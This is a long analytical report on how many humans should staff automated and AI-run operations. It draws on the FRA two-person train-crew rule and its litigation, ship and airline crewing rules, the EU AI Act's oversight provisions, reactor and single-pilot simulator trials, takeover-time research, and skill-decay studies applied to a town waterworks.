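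In July 2013, a crude-oil train that its one-person crew had parked for the night rolled downhill into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. But Canadian investigators couldn't conclude that the size of the crew had contributed to the accident. A second person might have set more hand brakes, or might have made the same mistake as the first.

The accident started a dispute that was still going thirteen years later. The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that they were less safe, and it tried to stop individual states from setting their own minimums. The withdrawal also relied on a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which found no concrete evidence that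 two-person crews were safer. FreightWaves, in *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, notes that the railways' trade association had commissioned it. (The headline is misleading, since the court rejected the challenge.)

In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal. The court reasoned that overriding the states amounted to a national one-person rule, and that the FRA had no better data for that than for a two-person rule.

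When the FRA brought back the two-person rule, eight railways and trade groups sued. The larger railways argued, with some justification, that the FRA still had no data showing that one-person crews were less safe. The FRA cited a 41% rise in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles. But most trains in those years had at least two people aboard, so the rise is weak evidence about one-person crews. The FRA itself said it could not put a money value on the rule's benefits. The industry also points to hundreds of smaller railways that it says run one-person trains successfully (FreightWaves, *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*).

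The FRA's better argument was based on the work conductors do. The agency identified eight of a conductor's safety functions that Positive Train Control, an automatic braking system, does not perform, and noted that the system sometimes fails. Conductors also set hand brakes, uncouple cars to let an ambulance across the track, and tell firefighters what a burning car contains. A former engineer testified that when the horn and bell failed to move a small child off the track, his conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and saved the child.

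This task analysis, along with some testimony, makes a fairly convincing case that somebody has to be able to do these jobs, but a less convincing one that this person must always ride on the train. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, so a conductor in the cab may need an hour to walk to the last car. A conductor in a truck might get there sooner on a line beside a road, but much later in the mountains. Which works better depends on the time margin on each route, and a railway has to work out roughly that when it seeks special approval.

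On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The majority held that an agency may act before harm occurs, relying on research, testimony and informed prediction without statistical proof. It added that the railways had produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, objected that the FRA had not named any accident caused by having one person instead of two, had not properly explained its change of position since 2019, and had ignored the labour cost of keeping the second person.

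The majority's point about waiting is stronger than it may look, because a study of crew size would need so much data. If one-person crews had 20% more human-factor accidents than the 2022 rate, a study would need about 320 million train miles with each kind of crew to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level, which are the usual statistical standards. The trains would also have to be comparable. They aren't, because the largest railways run their main lines with at least two people, while the one-person trains belong to smaller railways with simpler operations. No realistic amount of data would show whether crew size affects the risk of a disaster on the scale of Lac-Mégantic.

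The judges considered only whether the FRA had acted reasonably and within its powers, and a reasonable regulator could probably have chosen differently. The National Taxpayers Union, which filed a brief against the rule, expects the railways to ask the full court to rehear the case and then to appeal to the Supreme Court. The large railways have also asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule, but the transportation secretary and the president's nominee to head the FRA both promised to keep it, as FreightWaves reported in *Trump’s FRA nominee vows to uphold 2-person train crews*.

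### Ships and airliners

International law requires every large merchant ship to have a sufficient crew, but doesn't set the number. The country whose flag the ship flies, called the flag state, issues a safe-manning document listing how many people must be aboard and which certificates they must hold. Under principles that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted in 2011, the owner proposes a crew and explains how that crew would handle emergencies. The flag state then considers the ship's size, cargo, routes and level of automation. This is much like the arrangement under Part 53, although some flag states review proposals more thoroughly than others, and owners can choose their flag.

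Safe-manning rules have dealt with the failure of automation for decades, because many ships have engine rooms that run unattended at night. These ships can sail with fewer engineers, but if the alarms or remote controls fail, the engineers have to go back to standing watch around the clock. That means eight hours a day each for three engineers, or twelve for two. International rest rules permit twelve-hour days for a while, but such days leave little time for repairs. A minimum crew set on the assumption that the automation works can therefore be too small when it fails, unless the flag state has considered that case. Nobody can join the ship in mid-ocean, so only the crew already aboard can take over.

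Autonomous ships put some or all of these people ashore. The IMO has been writing a code for such ships, and under the timetable it agreed in June 2025, its safety committee was to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026. A mandatory code is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. In earlier work on the code, an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who might not have to be aboard but should have the means to intervene. That establishes who is responsible, but if the steering fails, a master ashore still needs somebody to reach it, and a tug may be a day away.

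In the United States, two rules govern the minimum number of pilots on a large airline's flights. To certify a large aircraft, the manufacturer must show how many pilots are needed to handle the workload of flying, navigating, communicating and managing the systems. Where the operating rules call for two pilots, the manufacturer must also allow for one becoming incapacitated. The operating rules require at least two pilots on every flight by a large airline, even in an aircraft that one person could legally fly in private use, so a manufacturer can't reduce the number to one even with a very good autopilot and a persuasive workload analysis. Studies of single-pilot flight have not so far changed this requirement.

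### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law on human oversight of AI specifically. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output, and bring them to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

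Neither article sets a general number of overseers. The one exception is for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police, border and asylum work is exempt. These people check the match but don't have to take over any of the AI's work.

The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but it is less clear whether that covers an AI that runs a town's pumps. An explanatory passage in the Act, as adopted in 2024, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. That could exclude an AI that runs the pumps, because the waterworks needs it to function. But the Act's general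 definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, which could cover it.

Even if the Act applies, the town would need a competent overseer and a working stop button, but not anyone who can run the plant by hand. If the town has reason to think the AI has become dangerous, Article 26 requires it to suspend use, but the Act does not specify who then doses the chlorine. The postponed start dates are December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as infrastructure, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

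### Fixed numbers and justified numbers

A fixed crew number is easy to enforce. An inspector can board a train and count two people, and the railway can't argue that its software makes one of them unnecessary. A number justified by an analysis is harder to check, because the inspector has to know whether the analysis still describes the plant. This takes expertise, and the company that pays for the crew usually knows far more about the operation than the regulator does.

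Fixed numbers are slow to change, however. The nuclear table dates from 1983, the NRC's guidance on exemptions from 2005, and the rule that lets new plants do without the table from 2026. For those 43 years the requirement was based on a type of control room that some designers no longer planned to build. A fixed number can also be too low, and an operator who meets it has little legal reason to check whether more people are needed. A reactor with four licensed people meets the requirement even if four are too few to handle a fire during a flood.

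The train rule is a compromise that might suit AI-run operations better than either pure form. It sets a default crew size and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go lower. Who carries that burden matters because nobody has the data. The FRA went from no minimum in 2019 to a minimum of two in 2024 without new statistics on crew size, mainly by changing how it acted without them. A regulator of AI-run waterworks would also start without data. If it had to prove that one person is too few, the town's three posts may be gone before there is any evidence to collect. Requiring the utility to prove that one is enough would keep the posts in place until somebody runs a convincing test.

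A reactor's design changes slowly, under formal control, but a vendor may update an AI controller every month. A regulator's approval of a smaller crew would therefore need either an expiry date or a list of changes that cancel it and restore the default crew.

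## Trials that test whether a smaller crew can cope

Two of the most detailed public tests of smaller crews had opposite results. In 2021 the NRC accepted that three licensed operators could run twelve small reactors from one control room. In 2025 researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) could not show that an airliner would be as safe with one pilot awake during cruise as with two. Both tests are useful to a utility that wants to go below a default crew.

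### Twelve reactors and three operators

NuScale planned a plant with up to twelve small reactors and a single control room. The NRC's 1983 table covers at most two reactors per control room, and the same rule requires an operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to twelve operators. NuScale thought six people would be enough. In August 2016 it tested two crews of six in a simulator, each on three demanding scenarios, and both finished the required tasks with time to spare. In May 2019 it tested crews of three, each with two operators at the controls and a supervisor who was also the shift manager.

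NuScale (2021) describes both tests in a report that includes the NRC's evaluation. The company wrote three new scenarios for the second test, because participants might have read the old ones. It used a randomiser to pick high-workload tasks and added failures of the plant's automation. In one scenario, a reactor core suffered damage whatever the crew did. In another, a serious accident at one reactor coincided with trouble at a second. The third affected every reactor at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

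The participants already had 260 hours of classes and 120 hours in the simulator from an earlier test of the control room. Before the three-operator test, they had four more hours of classes and 30 hours of simulator practice. Only 3 of the 20 test events had come up in that practice, so the crews couldn't pass by repeating what they had rehearsed.

Both crews completed every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. Both put aside an administrative task to deal with a disturbance at a reactor, which NRC staff thought was the right priority, and one crew never finished it. The operators also rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire developed by NASA. The averages for the three posts were 13, 18 and 21. The highest score was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario in which the crew could not succeed. The operators scored between 90% and 100% on examiners' questions about the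 state of the plant.

These results are good, but the test was very small. Two crews each ran three scenarios, and six successes in six runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). Even that figure is valid only if the runs were independent, and the same six people produced all of them.

The test also can't directly show how halving the crew affected performance, because the scenarios changed too. A closer comparison comes from a warm-up exercise before the 2019 test, in which the three-person crews ran the scenarios that six-person crews had faced in 2016. The smaller crews finished the timed tasks on time, reported similar workloads and had the same average awareness score, 93%. NuScale had no safeguards to stop participants from looking up those scenarios beforehand, though the NRC thought it unlikely that anyone had. If nobody did, half of the six-person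 crew was probably not needed in those scenarios.

An older study was better designed to separate the effect of crew size from the effect of the plant. In *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (2000), Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau compared normal and minimum crews in simulators of a conventional plant and an advanced plant. The work was part of the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. They concluded that staffing decisions should be based on a plant's design, including how it divides work between people and automation. NuScale's result fits that conclusion well.

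### A plant that needs little from its operators

A *design-basis accident* is one that a plant's designers must show it can withstand. In NuScale's safety analysis, the plant withstands all of these accidents without any action by operators. When it certified the design, the NRC (2023) explained that coolant circulates naturally, a shared pool of water absorbs the heat, and the plant needs neither emergency diesel generators nor pumps to inject water into the core after an accident.

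In rarer accidents, when several safety systems fail together, two human actions matter, and one operator can perform either from the control room. In the tightest case NuScale analysed for the 2016 test, the crew had about 90 minutes to add water. NuScale argued that extra operators would not improve the chance of success, which seems right for actions this simple.

The NRC therefore approved the three-person crew only for plants that meet certain conditions. The plant's safety analysis must still not rely on operator actions in design-basis accidents, and the two important actions must remain easy to recognise and possible for one person. The control room must also keep the displays and alarms that lead operators directly to the right procedure. NuScale was planning a more powerful version of the reactor, and NRC staff said that further evaluation would be needed if the change broke these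 conditions.

Other people share the work with the three operators. The test assumed that a fourth person, without a licence, would handle calls to outside agencies. Other staff fight fires, give medical help and refuel the reactors.

The test was easier than a real emergency might be, because all three operators were in the control room throughout. The staffing plan allows one of them to be anywhere on site, so an emergency could begin with only two in the control room. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that two operators could begin stabilising the reactors and leave some of the emergency paperwork and phone calls until the third returned. The NRC accepted the answer because each important action needs only one person.

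That is a reasonable inference from this reactor's design, but no run in the test checked it. The same inference would fail at the town's waterworks. If one of the three operators were away, nobody would start pumps or test the water, and the plant does not run unattended.

The NRC's 2023 certification kept the original crew of six. A company that builds the certified design but wants only three operators has to apply for an exemption, citing the 2019 test as its technical basis.

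### One pilot awake

Airlines put extra pilots on many long flights so that they can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which only two pilots would be aboard and one would sleep during cruise while the other flew alone. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to examine whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

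*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest, waiting in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, while the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second failed just as the captain came back.

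To allow for grogginess after sleep, the procedure required returning captains to wait until 15 minutes after the call before touching the controls or joining in decisions. In the medical scenario, five of the nine didn't wait, and one was at work about three minutes after the call. The captains hadn't been asleep, so the trial provides little evidence about grogginess. It does suggest that a staffing plan can't rely on people to stay out of an emergency for a set time.

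Flying alone in the medical scenario was not especially hard work, with a median mental demand rating of 3 out of 10. Judgement was the bigger problem, as six of the nine lone pilots called the captain back only when they had to divert. Pilots who called earlier had a lighter workload. One lone pilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and the crew corrected the mistake after the captain returned. In another crew, the captain first chose Lisbon, having missed the same notice. A second pilot can catch mistakes made by either the pilot who was flying alone or the one who was resting.

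A smaller experiment used real sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, planned to have ten crews visit an A320 simulator twice each, but recruited only five, who came once. The crews arrived at 3 a.m., and later the first officer slept in the cockpit with electrodes on his face while the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned rest period of two and a half hours. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement. The first two crews had the same engine fire 40 minutes after their rest period ended.

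| Average minutes after the engine fire began | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Press the engine's fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The crews with a newly woken pilot were about as fast as the other crews on the urgent steps. The large gap in the last row is for a non-urgent step and comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs and checked his own actions as best he could, although a roster would have shown two pilots on that flight.

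Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while alone. The early start and a ban on coffee and snacks probably contributed. The captains were also reluctant to wake their colleagues, even though they quickly recognised that the closed airport met the criteria for doing so. With so few crews, Fischer and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and there could easily be a real difference despite the similar times.

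*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined these experiments with a pilot survey and earlier research. Pilots in the A320 trial struggled to work as a crew again after one pilot's rest was interrupted, partly because that pilot had just woken up and had missed more than an hour of the flight. They had no set procedure for the handover, so a better briefing might help. Based on the earlier research, Zon and Roelen allowed for up to 35 minutes of grogginess, more than twice the waiting time in the A350 trial.

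Some emergencies leave only seconds to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act. Zon and Roelen doubted that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand the situation and get a mask on within 15 seconds.

They also looked for substitutes for the second pilot and found none adequate. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and no instrument they reviewed could match a human colleague. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late or miss the signs. No technology could replace all the cross-checking that two pilots do. Healthy pilots also take a toilet break a little more than every two hours on average, but the proposed solo shift lasted up to two and a half hours,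 and the lone pilot could not leave the seat.

Manufacturers said that new aircraft systems would help with some of this, but did not supply the details. Zon and Roelen therefore couldn't estimate how well systems for monitoring the pilot or supporting a handover would work. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA said, slightly more cautiously, that equal safety could not be "sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs.

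Neither statement means the researchers showed the idea to be dangerous, and a different cockpit might pass. EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. The same order would suit an AI-run plant, because a backup system that fails its first real test does much less harm while a second person is still there.

### How much time extra people save

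The reactor and airline trials compared small crews with a required standard, whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2010 *Report on Residential Fireground Field Experiments* measured how much faster larger crews were. Crews of two, three, four or five people per fire engine or ladder truck tackled fires in a purpose-built two-storey house. Researchers timed 22 tasks, including getting water onto the fire and searching the rooms.

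Four-person crews finished the whole set of tasks about 30% faster than two-person crews, saving about seven minutes, and about 25% faster than three-person crews. A fifth person did not shorten the total time in a house of this size, though the report noted that larger or more dangerous buildings could be different. The firefighters' union helped run the study and had an interest in larger crews, but it is unlikely to have invented the finding that a fifth person saved no time.

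Doubling the crew saved much less than half the time, probably because some tasks have to wait for others. A town that plans to make up for a late start by calling in more people would likely face a similar limit. Extra operators can wash several filters at once, but the chlorine still takes just as long to work.

A fire service can use the fire trials to set a minimum crew only after it decides how long a fire may burn before water reaches it. At the waterworks, the amount of water in the tanks already sets the deadline.

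### Why the verdicts differed

NuScale went from six operators to three, and the airline proposal would go from two pilots on duty to one. Both halve the crew, but they do so in very different conditions:

| | Twelve reactors, three operators | Airliner in cruise, one pilot awake |
|---|---|---|
| What people must do in an emergency | Nothing in design-basis accidents, two simple actions in rarer ones | Diagnose the fault, choose an airport, manage the flight and talk to controllers |
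| Shortest time to act | About 90 minutes in the tightest case analysed | 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask after a sudden loss of pressure |
| If one person can't act | Two others are on site | The other pilot has to wake up and recover |

House fires are in between. People have to do almost everything and the fire grows every minute, but a crew of four that loses one member can keep working, though more slowly.

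The last row of the table may matter most when a crew is already small. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, but it is hard to think of one that would explain a contrast this large.

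Milder problems are much more common. In a survey for the EASA project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation (apparently including severe tiredness) in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, roughly one in every 200 lone shifts of two and a half hours would include an episode. The estimate is rough because pilots who had noticed an episode may have been more likely to respond, and episodes that nobody noticed weren't counted.

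The NRC also had better information. Its staff could examine a specific design, watch recordings of the runs and read a list of tasks with their completion times, while the aviation researchers had to judge a proposal whose most important safeguards were mainly promises. Sample size doesn't explain the different verdicts, since NuScale passed with two crews and the A350 trial had nine. The NRC relied mainly on the reactor's design and used the test as a check.

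### A trial for an AI-run plant

A comparable trial at the waterworks should start timing when the AI fails, with the operators wherever they would normally be. In the town's plan for an on-call crew, phoning people and travel take 2.5 of the 6 hours needed to restore safe water. A trial that began with three alert operators at the control desk would leave out the calls and travel, and most of the ways people fail to turn up. Some runs should start at night, and the trial should continue until a second shift has taken over.

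The examiners would have to switch off everything the AI provides, including its advice and any of the town's alarm summaries, demand forecasts or maintenance notes that it produces. NuScale's crews, by contrast, kept their displays, and the approval depends on those displays. The plant should also start the trial in a condition that a failing AI might leave, with low tanks and some valves in odd positions.

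Choosing participants by lot from the roster would avoid testing only the best operators. They should have no more practice than usual, since a crew fresh from 30 hours in a simulator resembles the town's real crew only if the town regularly pays for that training. Partway through some runs, an examiner should send one person home without warning. If only that person can test the water, the town will learn that the crew depends on them, which an average workload score would not show.

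The town should also run the same scenarios with four people. If crews of three fail and crews of four succeed, the town needs the fourth post. If both fail at the same step, the equipment is the more likely cause.

These trials require a simulator that shows how the plant behaves without its AI, which may be hard to build after the AI has run for years without being turned off. The vendor would have to explain what its system does and how it can fail. If the vendor refuses, the town, like the aviation researchers, will be unable to show that the smaller crew is safe enough.

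Even a well-designed trial would leave a lot of uncertainty. The nine people on the town's list can form only three separate crews at a time. If each crew passes three scenarios, the nine successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. To show with 95% confidence that crews fail less than 1% of the time, the town would need 299 independent runs without a failure, far more than a workforce of that size could complete. A few runs can expose a crew that is clearly too small, but they can't prove that three people are enough. To make a strong case for three posts, the town would also have to change the plant so that it needs less from them, and a larger storage tank might help more than another dozen test runs.

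## How well people take over from automation, and how fast skills fade

A crew that passes a trial this year could fail the same trial in three years if an AI does all the work in between. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operators need to be more skilled than average, but automation has removed the everyday work that kept them skilled. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

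She illustrated the loss with a routine adjustment. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only watched a plant for years may control it like a beginner. At the town's waterworks, such an operator might see the chlorine readings swing without knowing whether a pump is faulty or their own corrections are too large.

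Operators may also take over late. Bainbridge noted that people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so they depend on alarms. But a controller that compensates for a fault, such as the hidden valve leak at the waterworks, can delay the alarm until it can no longer compensate.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators and ran no experiment of her own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the problems she described remain. Researchers have since tested both parts of her argument by studying how well people take over at short notice and how quickly they lose unused skills.

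### Taking over at short notice

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, until the program failed. People with less *situation awareness*, which means knowing what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness most likely because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

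That finding suggests giving people part of the work so that they stay involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes experiments with this approach. By 2014, researchers had pooled 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened performance when people had to return to manual control. This trade-off was much steeper when the automation chose actions instead of just analysing information, although few experiments tested that step. The pooled results showed no level of automation below which people got the benefits without doing worse when they took over.

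This supports the earlier distinction between operators who type in an AI's recommendations and operators who only watch it act, but it doesn't show how many people a plant needs. The pooled analysis ranked conditions as better or worse without measuring by how much, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. A utility can reasonably rely on these experiments for the direction of the effect, but would have to measure its size at its own plant.

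There is far more data on drivers taking over from self-driving cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from an alert, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown.

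Some of the differences between conditions were large compared with that average:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time before the deadline | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

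Drivers with more time often used it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats, so a slow takeover isn't always bad. For staffing, it matters more that drivers were one second faster after a single earlier takeover, because nobody has had that experience at a plant where the AI has never failed. Zhang and colleagues recommended preparing and training drivers instead of designing new kinds of alert, which they expected to save little time.

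The averages probably understate how long drivers take to respond in emergencies, because they leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where drivers were in no physical danger. The pooled figures cover only how soon drivers touched the controls, not whether they then did the right thing. Some of the experiments measured this too, and drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. According to earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, a fully distracted driver needs more than 7 seconds to take over successfully, and 10 seconds seems adequate. That is several times longer than it takes to touch the brake.

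### Understanding takes longer than touching the controls

In process plants the gap is much wider. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They could have read every dial in a minute or two. They spent the rest of the time working out what the readings meant for the next few hours.

When a tank is 60% full, the operator needs to know whether it is filling or emptying, whether the morning peak is still to come, which filter is due for a wash and whether someone has already tried the spare pump. A person who has been running the plant knows these things because they made the decisions, but someone who has just arrived has to reconstruct them from records, and an AI's records may list its actions without the reasons for them. The pilots in the A320 trial had a milder version of this problem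 after missing more than an hour of the flight.

The operators Bainbridge described were taking over a working plant, presumably with a colleague there to brief them. The town's on-call crew would arrive at night, after a failure, with nobody to ask. The town's plan allows them an hour to work out what state the plant is in. That is probably the least certain figure in the calculation, and if the work took three hours instead, the two-hour margin would be gone.

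Bainbridge suggested that operators could gain time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. The town's crew could learn to put the pumps on fixed settings and stop all dosing changes before trying to diagnose the problem. This works only if the fixed settings are safe in every likely kind of failure, which the town has to check beforehand. For faults that do damage within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

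### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a good group for studying how skills fade, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA. A second pilot sat beside each of them and carried out orders, but didn't point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

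The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with all the main automation off, but during arrival and approach they did not make significantly more errors in holding course, speed and altitude by hand than with the autopilot. They were somewhat rusty, and Casner and colleagues thought they could use more practice, but few of the errors mattered.

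Without the computer that normally keeps track of the route, the same pilots had much more trouble. They could still tune the older radio-navigation equipment and fly to a beacon, but they made errors later, when they had to look at a chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

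The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often didn't respond correctly. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit worked. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Half of the group set it off at least four times, and one pilot set it off 13 times. That failure is hard for any pilot to handle, because no instrument in the cockpit showed the true speed.

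Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggested that pilots might keep their skills by closely following what the automation does, but they weren't sure that people can learn to do this with a system that rarely fails.

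The study has no record of how these pilots performed before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that partly fills this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They still controlled the aircraft well, but were significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. This agrees with the later result, although the pilots in the 1971 experiment had stopped flying altogether.

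This pattern is discouraging for an AI-run plant. People are likely to remember how to turn a valve or start a pump, but they lose the ability to work out which valve to turn. That is also the task an AI is most likely to have taken over.

Operators who can't run the town's plant could therefore pass a test that only requires them to start the pumps. An examiner could instead give them a false tank reading, similar to the instrument failures in the pilot study, and see whether they check it against the flow meters before acting on it. The faults should vary between tests. Pilots who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

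### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers have studied forgetting for more than a century, often with military funding. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of this work, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Running an automated plant by hand can be the same kind of task.

The best-known summary of how fast skills fade is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) restates its results and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement. Both express losses in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An average person who loses one standard deviation falls below about five-sixths of the group's starting scores.

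| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy in movement skills (studies up to 1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (1 to 7 days) | 0.13 |
| 1 to 3 months | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 6 to 12 months | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 2.51 |

Arthur and colleagues report smaller losses after one to three months than after a week. People don't get better by waiting, so the figures in each row probably come from different studies with different tasks. The bottom row of their results comes from only three data points. According to Tatel, the first-week results differ because the 1998 analysis also covered skills that depend on remembering facts. That would fit the results for pilots, whose thinking skills were more fragile than their handling skills.

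Tatel then added newer research, bringing the total to 457 sources. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lose half of the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. An operator returning after half a year may still work quickly but make many more mistakes, which a supervisor who judges readiness by speed would miss.

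These are averages over very different tasks, and most of the evidence covers short gaps, so a utility shouldn't rely heavily on any single curve. In the main part of Tatel's analysis, 44% of the gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. The AI at the ENEOS chemical plant has already been in control for longer than nearly all of those gaps. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered 35 studies of workplace training and found a moderate loss overall, but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

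Some individual results are much worse than the averages. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying, so counting certificates would have overstated how many still had the skills.

### How often people need to practise

A simple formula shows how a utility could turn a rate of forgetting into a practice schedule. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator who has just practised a task gets it right 95% of the time, and that this success rate falls exponentially:

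success rate after *t* months = 0.95 × exp(−*t*/24)

The 24 sets the speed of forgetting, and a smaller number means a faster decline. If the town requires a success rate of at least 80%, it has to find the time at which the formula gives 0.80:

*t* = 24 × ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 4.1 months

The operator then has to practise at least every 4.1 months, or about three times a year. The answer changes a good deal with the starting level and the speed of forgetting:

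| Success rate just after practice | Fast forgetting (12 in the formula) | Medium (24) | Slow (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months | 2.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 95% | 2.1 months | 4.1 months | 8.2 months |
| 99% | 2.6 months | 5.1 months | 10.2 months |

Raising operators' starting level from 90% to 99% through better initial training nearly doubles the gap the town can allow, because an operator who starts at 90% has little room to get worse.

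An 80% standard for each person also results in a lower success rate for the crew. If the town fills three posts, and each operator has an independent 80% chance of doing their job correctly, all three succeed only 51% of the time. For the crew to reach 80%, each operator needs about 93%, and the formula then gives a maximum of 17 days between sessions. Crew members can catch some of each other's mistakes, so the real requirement is probably less severe. But if the posts need different skills, there may be nobody else on shift who would notice a mistake such as a wrong chlorine dose.

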